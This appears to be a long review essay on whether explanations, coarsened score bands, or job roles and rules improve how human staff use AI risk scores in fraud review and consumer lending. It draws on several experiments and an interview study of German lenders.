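| Score and random reasons | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Score and irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The score alone made analysts significantly faster and more accurate. Regret hardly changed, because almost all of the gain in accuracy came from declining fewer honest payments, and declining an honest payment is the less costly kind of mistake.

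Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the number of payments escalated. TreeSHAP slowed analysts down by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and both differences were significant. LIME slowed them down by about 6 seconds, which was not a significant difference.

These times include ten minutes per escalated payment for the senior colleague's work. Without that allowance, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with the real explanations. Fewer escalations also account for 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, since analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it.

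LIME had the highest accuracy but the worst regret. In 100 typical payments, analysts declined about 3.4 fewer honest customers and approved about 1.6 more frauds with LIME than with the score alone. This raises accuracy, but if every payment were for $100, the retailer would save about $270 on the honest customers and lose about $480 on the frauds.

With payments of equal size, though, this would raise regret only from about 9.1% to 9.7%, well short of the 11.6% in the table. Much of the rest may be bad luck with the payments, since each condition used a different batch. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without any analysts, the retailer's model would have had a regret of 16.4% on LIME's batch and 10.2% on TreeInterpreter's. LIME's analysts therefore seem to have had harder or more expensive cases. The difference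 in regret between LIME and the score alone was also not significant, so the table doesn't show that LIME is the worst of the three methods.

The explanations did change how analysts felt. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Analysts also rated the information on the screen more highly when it included explanations. But they did not escalate fewer cases to senior colleagues, as might be expected if they were really surer of their decisions. They were surest with LIME, which the same three people had liked least in 2021, when one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations.

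### Reasons with no connection to the score

The two placebo conditions tested whether the content of an explanation matters. One listed features picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the internet address or the seconds on the payment's timestamp. Both colored the reasons red or green at random. Regret was 9.0% with random reasons and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, about the same as with the real explanations.

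The analysts noticed something was wrong when the reasons were nonsense. Their confidence returned to about what it had been with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had no score, even though the details and the score were still on the screen. So a list of reasons reassured them only if the reasons made sense, but their decisions were about as good with nonsense reasons as with real ones.

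Perhaps the real reasons contained nothing useful, or perhaps the analysts had stopped paying much attention to the list by the time they saw the placebos, which came last. In interviews afterwards, one analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations could point to data worth a closer look, but that he considered them carefully only if they kept agreeing with his experience. Another ignored explanations that made no sense, which made him faster. The third read and double-checked each one. With only three analysts, it is hard to say which habit is typical.

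### How much three analysts can show

The researchers used every analyst available for this retailer, but the small number still limits what the experiment can show, as does the number of frauds. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, so explanations would have had to change the share caught by roughly 13 percentage points for the difference to be significant, even at the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.10. The share fell by 9 to 11 points with the real explanations, which might be chance or actual harm.

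The regret figures are similarly uncertain. Martin and colleagues give 90% intervals of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% for TreeSHAP. Roughly combined, these intervals are consistent with TreeSHAP lowering regret by up to 2.4 points or raising it by up to 3.4. A reduction of two points would be worth a lot to a retailer, and this experiment could easily have missed it. The researchers also recalculated regret using many other cost assumptions and found no significant difference between conditions under any of them.

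All three analysts also went through the stages in the same order, with details first, then the score, then explanations, so practice could account for some of the gain in speed and accuracy that seemed to come from the score. Practice is unlikely to be why the analysts slowed down when given explanations, since it normally makes people faster. It also doesn't easily account for their confidence, which rose with the real explanations and fell again with the placebos at the end.

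The analysts got no feedback during the experiment, whereas at work they regularly hear which payments they got wrong. They also had fewer payments to review than at work, and at least some checked the listed reasons more carefully than they might have on a busy day, which could exaggerate the loss of time. The experiment used one model and payments made to one retailer in autumn 2019. Explanations might be more useful at a retailer with different customers, frauds or screens.

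Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as dramatically different from those of 2021, and attribute this to their more realistic design. The fraud rate cannot fully explain the difference. If the analysts in 2021 had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of honest payments at a fraud rate of 15%, their accuracy would have been about 72% with the score alone and 78% to 81% with explanations, so explanations would still have looked helpful. It seems more likely that the 2021 analysts did unusually badly with the score alone, on a sample of only 200 payments, and so had more room to improve. They may also have behaved differently because half the payments they reviewed were fraudulent.

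Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The paper on the rerun describes the gain from explanations in 2021 as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues say that it was not. The two experiments' results on explanations therefore differ less than that paper suggests. The main difference is in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other.

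### Models in place of analysts

Because analysts' time is scarce, Martin and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated users. These were machine-learning models trained to predict fraud from what an analyst would see: the payment details, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500 others. Regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% without an explanation. None of the three explanation methods produced significantly lower regret than no explanation.

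A simulated user reads every field, never gets tired and cannot feel reassured. If even this user gains nothing measurable from explanations, the analysts' results are less likely to be due to carelessness. But the simulation can't show whether explanations help people find the right field on a crowded screen, since a model doesn't need that help. It is therefore stronger evidence that attributions add little information than that they are useless to people. The test was also small, and its intervals were as wide as those for the analysts.

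Martin and colleagues then removed the payment details and left only the score and the six listed features. Regret was almost unchanged with TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, but rose to 15.2% with LIME. This suggests that a good short list could replace much of a screen with 112 fields, and save time instead of adding to it. The researchers interviewed the analysts about this idea but did not test it on them. When a payment is honest, analysts consider many features about equally important, so six may not be enough to satisfy them that nothing is wrong.

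### A lending game in which explanations lowered accuracy

In the fraud experiments, explanations mostly left decisions unchanged. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found a clearer harm among 607 members of the public recruited online. Each participant played an investor who could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. The investor received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so lending made sense if repayment was more likely than not. The borrowers were real people from an earlier study at a German university who had already decided whether to repay.

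Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, including patience, competitiveness, agreeableness and whether the borrower had older siblings. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI system's prediction, then ten alone again. The last ten decisions involved the same borrowers as the first ten, but nobody told participants this. During the middle stage, about half also saw LIME explanations, as red and green bars for each trait. Bauer and colleagues gave no feedback between decisions, so participants could not learn from their results.

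| Share of correct decisions | Prediction only | Prediction and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before the AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Alone, after the AI | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The AI was right about 69.8% of the borrowers, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. The group that was shown explanations ended up less accurate than it had been before getting any help.

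The bars showed that the AI treated competitiveness as a strong sign against repayment and patience as a strong sign for it, while agreeableness hardly mattered. Compared with participants who saw only predictions, those who also saw the bars gave much more weight to competitiveness and patience, less to agreeableness, and about 27% less to the prediction itself. Although they relied on the AI less, they thought it was about as accurate as the other group did, guessing on average that it was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 70.6%.

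Most of the harm from explanations involved borrowers' competitiveness. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, participants with explanations refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for those without. Judging by the reported accuracy in these cases, nearly all those refusals were mistakes. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, but participants who saw the long red bar seem to have marked the borrower down for it again. A loan officer could do the same with Marta. Her 20% already includes 4 points for the missed payment, so an officer who reads that line and adds more for it overstates her risk.

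In the final stage, when participants no longer had the AI, those who had seen explanations still gave extra weight to competitiveness and patience, but agreeableness returned to roughly its original importance. Before seeing the AI, participants had considered agreeableness the most important trait and suspected that competitive people would not repay. They kept only the lessons that agreed with their existing opinions. Here too, the explanations reassured participants, more about their own beliefs than about the AI.

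### The same bias in property experts

Members of the public playing an abstract game are very different from loan officers, so Bauer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 experts from the German property industry. The experts estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. Before and after the main task, the experts said how many euros they thought each feature added or subtracted.

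Experts who saw price predictions without explanations changed these figures by €165 on average, about as much as experts with no AI. Those who also saw SHAP values changed them by €299, generally towards the AI's values. An explanation had more influence when it pointed in the same direction as the expert's existing belief. For beliefs that experts held with confidence, it was about three times as influential.

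The experts then priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different market, without any help. When the district had few Green voters, those who had earlier seen explanations estimated €3,140 per square metre, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. When it had many Green voters, the first group estimated €6,092 and the second €4,600. Those who had seen explanations had applied a pattern from two western cities to a market where the AI had never shown it to them. Their estimates were not significantly more or less accurate than other people's.

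Bauer and colleagues illustrate the danger with a loan officer who learns from an AI system that phone-charging habits predict repayment, and starts judging his daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his phone. A more ordinary risk is that an officer who sees the same few reasons every day keeps using them after the bank has replaced the model, or applies them to a type of loan the model never covered.

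These results bear on risk scores only indirectly. The borrowers in the game had no credit history, the AI was only moderately accurate, and participants learned only at the end whether their decisions had been right. Loan officers eventually hear about some of the loans that go bad, which might correct a belief that makes them too lenient, but not one that makes them refuse too many people.

### Whether a different explanation would have worked

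Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments tested only general-purpose feature attributions. Amarasinghe and colleagues largely agree. They call for methods built for a particular job, and note that counterfactuals or examples of similar past cases might have done better. The analysts wanted three things that none of the explanations in the experiment offered: reasons they could easily check against the rest of the data, a record of how accurate such explanations had been for earlier payments, and the important information in one window so that they did not have to scroll.

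The choice of payments may also have mattered. Firms send analysts the payments the model is least certain about, and the reasons for a middling score may be less clear-cut than those for a very high or very low one. The explanation methods may therefore work better on other scores, but that is little help to a firm that needs them for uncertain cases.

Explanations helped the microlender's evaluators only when they had a detailed file. The fraud analysts could see more than a hundred fields, so a lack of detail can't explain why explanations didn't help them. However, they had less time than the evaluators and saw the score without first recording their own decision. Either difference might explain why explanations helped only the evaluators, but no experiment has varied these conditions while keeping the task the same.

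Results from other fields also suggest that time matters. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) tested experts working under time pressure on a language task. With the model's help, they scored at least 9.5 points below the model alone on F1, which combines the share of relevant cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. Highlighting the words that influenced the model did not consistently reduce over-reliance or under-reliance on it.

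### Evidence since 2025

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of many experiments and is updated automatically as new studies appear. It finds that AI assistance improves human performance more in experiments where the AI gives an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the best general evidence against the view that explanations don't improve decisions.

However, the comparison is between separate experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also measures improvement over people with no AI, which is an easier test than improvement over people with a score. By that standard, the rerun with fraud analysts would count in favour of explanations, because accuracy was 76.6% with the payment details alone and 81% to 83% with explanations. But accuracy was already 82.2% with the score alone. A firm that already shows its staff a score needs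 to know what the explanation adds, and the meta-analysis does not isolate that.

*AutoAnalysis* also finds that crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, tend to benefit less from AI than other participants, so the lending game may understate how much professionals would benefit. But explanations did not measurably help the fraud analysts either, and they were professionals.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model and compared participants' accuracy with the AI's. Of the participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with the two versions that varied how persuasive the text was. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, but it is consistent with the fraud results and suggests that more fluent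 explanations do not improve decisions by themselves.

Two experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) may offer the most useful new result for a bank. The team includes all three researchers from the lending game study. In both experiments, experts could either make a prediction themselves or hand the task to an AI system. Experts who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions judged their own ability more accurately than those who did not, handed over more tasks and chose better which ones to hand over. The benefit appeared mainly when experts saw from the explanation that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

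This is nearly the opposite of what happened to the property experts, who learned most from explanations that agreed with them. The format may be the reason. A general account at the start lets people question their own method, while a list of reasons beside each case makes it easy to look for points they already believe. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. An officer who knows his own limits will follow the score more often when it is more accurate than he is, but he still needs a way to recognise the files where it is wrong.

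## The case for showing a simpler score instead of an explanation

An officer who doubts an applicant and then sees a 60% chance of repayment may well keep his doubts, because 60% sounds lukewarm. A list of reasons gives him more to read but doesn't make the number sound any stronger. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose telling him only that the score is above 50%. This message contains less information, but they offer a theory of when it leads to better decisions, and it did so in their experiment with loan staff.

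Coarsening means merging many possible scores into a few bands. Lenders did this long before there was a theory of it. Examples include the traffic light in one German lending process and the systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders, which sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Firms often choose the cutoffs by rule of thumb, but Dreyfuss and Hoong want to calculate them. Their scores are chances of repayment, so a high score is good, whereas Marta's 20% was a chance of default.

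### Why less information can help

The model has an officer and a designer, who might be the manager who decides what the screen displays. The officer reads the application and forms his own estimate of whether the applicant will repay, but the designer can't see that estimate. The AI produces a score. The designer has already set a rule for how the screen displays scores, and the officer knows the rule, so nobody is deceiving him. He combines the display with his own estimate, then approves or refuses the application.

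The designer and the officer want the same outcome, but the designer judges decisions by the standard of an ideal Bayesian, who gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves. Real officers may give the AI too little weight or too much, or count a fact twice because it affects both their own reading and the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong don't need to know which mistake an officer makes. They mainly assume that a better score never makes him less willing to lend. The paper uses the term "disagreement regions" for the combinations of reading and score where he and the ideal Bayesian would decide differently. An officer who combines evidence perfectly has no such regions, and the paper proves that showing him the exact score is then best.

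An invented example shows how merging scores can shrink a disagreement region. It uses log-odds, a way of writing a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). This is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. If half of all applicants repay, an officer's belief can be written as

L(belief) = L(own reading) + w × L(AI score)

where L stands for log-odds and w is the weight he gives the AI. Suppose that he puts the applicant's chance of repayment at 35%, the AI puts it at 60%, and his w is only 0.3. Suppose also that scores above 50% average 90%. He approves if his belief is above 50%.

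| What the screen shows | Own reading | AI's contribution | Sum | Belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.62 | 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.12 | −0.50 | 38% | Refuse |
| "Above 50%" | −0.62 | 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.66 | 0.04 | 51% | Approve |

If the AI has already taken into account everything in the officer's reading, the best estimate is the AI's 60%, and approval is right. With exact scores, he would approve this kind of applicant only if the AI's score was at least 89%. The band groups the 60% applicant with applicants who score 95%, and he approves them all. A band also helps when the score is below 50%. An officer with a reading of 60% who sees a score of 40% ends up at 57% and approves. If he learns only that the score is below 50%, and such scores average 10%, he ends up at 44% and refuses.

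Merging scores into bands can also give a strongly sceptical officer less reason to change his mind than a very high exact score would. An officer whose own reading of an applicant is 25% would approve after seeing an exact score of 98%, because his belief would rise to 52%. If he is told only that the score is "above 50%", his belief rises to 39% and he refuses. In this example, officers follow the band when their own reading is between 34% and 66% and ignore it otherwise, so a band can still overcome a mild doubt.

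### Where to draw the line

If the designer knew the officer's own assessment of each file, he could pick a cutoff for that file. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, for an officer who departs from the Bayesian ideal, the best such cutoff always leads to better decisions than the exact score. In practice the designer doesn't know the officer's assessment and has to use the same cutoff for all files.

Their answer is the AI-only boundary, the score above which someone who knew only the score would approve the loan. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing cost the same, the boundary is 50%. In general, if a default costs C and a good loan earns G, the boundary is C / (C + G). For the bank in the earlier example, where a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, the boundary is a 91% chance of repayment. If that bank copied the 50% boundary from the experiment, it would be telling its staff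 to make loans that lose money.

The paper proves that the boundary is close to the best single line under two main conditions:

- A small move of the line hardly changes which officers follow the band, or few officers are close to switching.
- Among applicants who score exactly at the boundary, those for whom officers follow the band are about as good a risk as the rest.

A further technical condition is that the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as the line moves. If the departures from the two main conditions are no larger than a small number ε, the best line lies within Cε of the boundary, where C is a constant that depends on the setting. A bank would have to estimate C to know how many percentage points the error could be.

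The second condition always holds if officers have no information beyond the AI's inputs, but it can fail if they have more. Suppose officers learn bad news from telephone calls more often than good news. They refuse applicants with bad news whatever their band, so the applicants for whom they follow the band are better than their scores suggest, and the best line for them is below the boundary.

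The proof compares two-band displays with each other, so it doesn't establish that the best one leads to better decisions than the exact score when the same cutoff has to be used for every file. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat that as an empirical question.

The case for a simpler score also assumes that whoever sets the cutoff wants the best decision, but they may have other goals. In a laboratory experiment by Kaplan and Lindsay (2023), coarser information about workers' skills raised employment at the expense of employers' profits. A sales department that earns commission on loan volume could similarly set a cutoff that increases lending at the expense of the bank's profits.

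### Five displays and 149 loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong ran their experiment in October and early November 2024 with 149 people in the United States. All had worked for at least a year as loan officers, underwriters or processors, with an average of 12 years of experience. After ten practice applications, each participant judged fifty more in five blocks of ten, with a different display for each block, in random order.

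The applications came from the international lender Home Credit, which had granted the loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. Participants saw a short version with the loan amount, yearly payment, age, time in current job, income and three outside credit scores. They were told that the AI had all of this information and more. They earned ten cents for each correct approval or refusal, so the AI-only boundary was 50%.

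| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% band improved accuracy by 4 percentage points over the exact probability and by 6 over no AI, and both differences were significant. The exact probability was not significantly better than no AI. Accuracy with the bands at 30% and 70% was about as low as with no AI, so the benefit depended on where the line was drawn and not on simplicity alone. Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The 50% band closed about a third of the gap between accuracy with the exact probability and the AI's own accuracy.

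Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% band, about three seconds or 7% less than with the exact probability. Real explanations made the fraud analysts slower. The band may save time partly because people already turn difficult numbers into rough categories. *Coarse categories in a complex world* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2026) found that stock prices respond more sharply around category thresholds when a company is hard to value, and experiments with individual investors supported this. An officer who sees 60% may already think of it as "so-so", and the band replaces his category with one the bank has chosen.

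The details fit the theory fairly well. The band helped most when the AI's score was between 34% and 66%, where accuracy was 66.3% with the band and 57.8% with the exact probability. It also helped when the specialist's own reading was in that range (72.8% against 66.2%), but not when that reading was 33% or lower. These sceptical specialists approved about 9% of applicants with the band and 15% with the exact probability, as one would expect if a very high number sometimes persuades people whom "above 50%" does not.

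The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each display in Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024), *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, came with a different random batch of applications. Adjusting for this reduced the advantage over the exact probability from 4 points to 2.9, which was still significant. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage was 1.8 points and not significant. About a quarter of the full sample came from Prolific, a general survey platform, though they had to pass extra checks on their lending experience. The registered plan called for 300 participants, twice as many as took part, and significant effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimates. A benefit of 2 to 4 points seems a reasonable guess for this task.

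### Which specialists gained, and what they preferred

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that men gained much more than women from the 50% band. Compared with no AI, and after the same adjustment, the band raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, a difference that is only just significant. The gains over the exact probability were 4.8 points for men and 1.4 for women, but that difference is not significant, and the paper's simple averages show a larger gain for women (6.0 points) than for men (3.7). This evidence does not justify a bank choosing displays by gender.

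The results on experience are also weak. Less experienced specialists were 7.2 points more accurate with AI than without it, and more experienced ones were 3.7 points more accurate, but the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance. The paper reports that the less experienced group was 8 points less accurate without AI, but its simple averages show a gap of about 1 point (67.4% against 68.5%).

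A question about bicycles more clearly separated the people who did better with the band from those who did worse. Participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had flagged it, and again after an equally accurate AI machine had flagged it. The 113 who gave the machine less credit relative to the human did 4.4 points better on loans with the band than with the exact probability. The other 36 did 2.7 points worse with the band. The difference between the groups was significant and in the direction the theory predicts, since merging scores mainly helps people who give the AI too little weight. But the researchers examined ten traits, including this one, so the result needs to be replicated.

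Not all participants wanted the display that worked best. When offered a choice for two more applications, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 chose a band and 35 chose no AI. On average, those who chose a band would have given up 3.8 of the ten cents per case for it, and those who chose the exact probability would have given up 2.5 cents. But the second group would have paid 3.1 cents for a band, more than for the display they had chosen, so these sums are a rough guide at best. Many of those who chose a band also wanted the dividing line set above 50%, although accuracy was lowest with the line at 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest this is because lenders train staff to pick out clearly good applicants, which would make a high threshold feel natural.

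Some people might still do better with a different line. An officer who gives the AI very little weight may ignore "above 50%" but respond to "above 70%", because the average score behind the second message is higher. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate how that person combined their own reading with each display. Ten decisions per display are too few for a reliable estimate, so the statistical model also used data from similar specialists. They then simulated everybody's decisions on 1,000 new applications. The model kept 55% of specialists on the 50% line, moved 30% to the 70% line and 15% to the 30% line, and predicted that accuracy would be 2.5 points higher than with one line for everyone.

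That figure is a forecast by the same model that assigned the lines. In a second registration under the same title, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) planned to test it on 200 to 300 loan staff. Half would get personal lines, a quarter the 50% line, and a quarter a display that had done best or nearly best in the first stage. The July 2025 version of *Calibrated Coarsening* has no results from this test.

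### What a band costs an officer who knows more

Once the AI's score was known, the specialists' own reading of an application did not help to predict repayment, so an ideal officer would have followed the AI every time. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a band reduces under-reliance. It can't test whether officers with a band still recognise the files where the score is wrong, because the applications contained nothing that would have helped them do so. An alternative to the band is to let the AI decide alone, which would have been right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more than specialists with the best display. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that legal liability and regulation often oblige lenders to keep a person in the decision.

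A band can mislead staff who know something the AI doesn't. Suppose the officer with a reading of 35% bases it on a phone call that the AI has no record of, and the reading is as reliable as he thinks. An ideal Bayesian would add both pieces of evidence at full weight, −0.62 + 0.41 = −0.21 in log-odds, and arrive at 45%. The officer should therefore have refused, and following the band was a mistake. With this reading, he should approve only when the AI's score is above 65%.

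| AI score | Right decision | His decision with the exact score | His decision with "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 65% to 89% | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Above 89% | Approve | Approve | Approve |

For every 100 such applicants with a score of 60%, the officer makes about 11 fewer correct decisions with the band than with the exact score. For every 100 with a score of 80%, he makes about 37 more. So a band can help even an officer with real information, but only if he gives the AI far too little weight and enough applicants fall in the middle row. A colleague with the same information who weighs the AI properly would be right in all three rows with the exact score, so the band would only make his decisions worse. Before a bank can tell whether a band will help, it needs to know both how much information its officers have and how badly they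 underuse the score.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a task in which people did add information. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate and used that curve to predict which display would work best.

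The shape of the curve matters because merging replaces several estimates with their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are right about 65% of statements when the screen shows 60%, and about 85% when it shows 90%. With equal numbers of each, they are right 75% of the time overall. If the screen instead shows 75% for every statement and people are right only 72% of the time, merging has lowered their accuracy by 3 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues found a curve that sags in the middle like this, so their method predicted that exact estimates would be best whenever a person has to make every decision. A second experiment supported this prediction. A three-band display that they call Stoplight did about as well as exact estimates, but no better.

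Both results may be right for their own settings. The fact-checkers' judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), while the loan specialists had nothing to add. The method of Agarwal and colleagues also assumes that accuracy depends only on the average probability a display conveys, which is unlikely to hold when a person's information largely repeats the AI's. The fact-checkers were members of the public, and the Stoplight showed each band as a probability, not as a color or a "yes", so the experiment provides little evidence of how loan officers would react to a plain verdict.

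Agarwal and colleagues found that the fact-checkers also gave the AI too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. They responded to the AI's estimates about as strongly as they should have. If loan officers are similar, they would need to learn how unreliable their own readings are, and an explanation that raises their trust in the model would not teach them that. Experts in von Zahn and colleagues' experiments seem to have learned it from general explanations.

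As models improve, more tasks may come to resemble the loan experiment, where people have little to add. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate at their task than the AI alone. Such progress weakens the case for showing exact scores, but it strengthens the case for automation even more.

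### Bands compared with reasons

None of the five displays in the loan experiment included reasons, and the fraud experiments had explanations but no bands, so we can't tell from either whether bands work better than explanations. The 4-point gain from the band isn't comparable with the lack of any significant gain from feature attributions, because the tasks, costs and participants were all different.

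A band and an explanation also help with different mistakes. The band helps an officer who gives the score too little weight across many files, while the explanation is meant to help him find the one file where the score is wrong. Marta's officer needed both the reasons and the exact score to see that, without the missed payment, she would be close to the 15% limit. If the screen showed only "above 15%", even with the reasons listed beside it, he could not tell whether the correction would bring her near the limit or leave her far above it.

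A bank could show the band first and let the officer open the exact score and the reasons when he has information to add. Testing this would take an experiment with at least four displays (a band, reasons, both and neither) and staff who had spoken to the applicants. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have private information, such as interviews that the AI has not seen.

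## The case that job roles, rules and accountability decide how staff use a score

An adviser in a bank branch may think the red light beside a loan application is a mistake and still turn the customer away, because she has no authority to do anything else. Neither a better explanation nor a better-placed cutoff would change her decision. Some researchers therefore think that what the screen shows matters less than who may override a score, who takes the blame when a loan goes bad, and what the application form has room for.

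The experiments with microloan evaluators, fraud analysts and loan specialists can't test this view, because the participants' authority stayed the same whatever the screen showed. The main evidence comes from interviews in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), which studied how German lenders decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The team held a roundtable with 13 experts and then 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The other nine came from backgrounds including debt counselling, research, law, the financial supervisor BaFin and the credit bureau Schufa. From the transcripts, the team mapped the people and systems involved in a loan decision and listed factors that affect its quality. Their German-language practice report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), has more detail on what each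 employee is allowed to do.

### A traffic light that assigns the decision

The system combines the bank's data on the customer, such as income, spending and account history, with a credit bureau score, usually from Schufa. It then applies rules set by the bank's management and shows a green, yellow or red light. The interviewees said that these are ordinary if-then rules and that the bank's own system uses no machine learning.

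| Light | What the front-desk adviser does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approves, with no real discretion | The bank makes the loan |
| Yellow | Passes the case on, and may add a recommendation | A risk analyst reviews the case and decides |
| Red | Refuses, with no real discretion | Usually nothing; someone more senior looks again if the adviser spots an exceptional case or the customer insists |

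The traffic light does a different job from the bands that Dreyfuss and Hoong tested, although it too looks like a coarsened score. Their bands were meant to persuade loan specialists who were free to ignore them. In the German process, green and red are close to instructions, and yellow passes the decision to someone else. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants get a green light, 25 a red one and 15 a yellow one. Advisers would follow the system in about 85 cases whatever they thought of it, and a researcher who recorded only their decisions would find very high reliance. A new explanation on the advisers' screens could affect only what they write about the yellow cases and which red cases they escalate.

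Advisers can in principle look up the credit score and other data behind the light, but the system doesn't display them automatically. The interviewees said advisers seldom look, which is understandable if they can rarely act on what they find.

Risk analysts have much more freedom. They see an automated rating along with everything else the bank knows about the customer, and can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. According to Züger and colleagues, they usually make one or two decisions a day, whereas the fraud analysts in the earlier experiments spent about a minute on each payment. That daily figure may not be typical of small consumer loans. At two cases a day, a bank with 100 yellow lights a day would need 50 analysts.

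Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of handover for other fields too. They think it adds to the nine roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price had identified for people in automated processes, which include correcting the system's errors and taking over when it breaks down. With a yellow light, the bank has decided in advance that a person should handle the uncertain cases, even though nothing has broken down and there may be no error to correct. This arrangement can miss cases where the system is wrong but registers no uncertainty.

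### Cases with no field on the form

One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay was easily enough to live on until then. But the system recorded him as having no income, and the adviser said it would always reject him unless someone entered his circumstances differently. Handing uncertain cases to staff would not help this man, because a rule that requires a current income gives a clear answer, so somebody has to notice that the form leaves out relevant facts.

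The same thing happened with parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. The adviser had not expected the bank to be able to lend to them, but a colleague who processed applications found their situation understandable and told him to do everything manually.

Züger and colleagues call this special case handling, and propose it as a further role for people in automated processes. An employee recognises that the system can't process a case and sends it down another route. She has evidence that the system never received, whereas in an ordinary override she might simply weigh the same evidence differently. The researchers distinguish special case handling from what the legal scholar Jennifer Raso calls "manipulating the system", because these banks allow staff to make exceptions, so staff don't have to enter false data to get a sensible result.

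Manual cases could also make a bank's override rate misleading. If staff bypass the automated recommendation, they have nothing to override, so a bank could record few overrides even though its staff often use their own judgement.

This safeguard works only if the customer meets someone who can use it. The adviser complained that application forms on websites and in apps often have no free-text field, so a customer has nowhere to mention a pension that starts in ten months. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants to do the adviser's work themselves, including working out how to describe unusual circumstances in standard fields.

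Discretion can hurt customers as well. The adviser recalled hearing colleagues in the credit department turn down a business he considered sound because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A researcher who took part in the study had heard a bank representative say at a conference that his bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. Interviews can't show whether such refusals prevent losses or only turn away good borrowers.

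### Rules that staff call AI

Employees who worked closely with the system called it AI, while managers explained that it was not. One adviser said he wasn't sure the system was AI, but that it probably was. Some interviewees directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what the technology could do. Some used phrases such as "gut feeling" when asked how the automated decisions came about.

Someone who knows the system applies fixed rules to fixed fields can predict where it will fail, such as with anyone between a salary and a pension. Someone who thinks it learned from thousands of earlier retirees may assume it has already considered the severance pay. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the research institute where most of the team works, warns that poor technical knowledge could lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question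 them too much. The study didn't measure how often either happens.

### What else affects the reviewer

Understanding of the system is one of seven factors that Züger and colleagues identify at the level of the people involved.

| Factor | How it can affect a decision |
|---|---|
| Contact with the applicant | Advisers can prevent mistakes on the form and notice unusual circumstances |
| Freedom to decide | Analysts may reassess a case from scratch or stay close to the recommendation |
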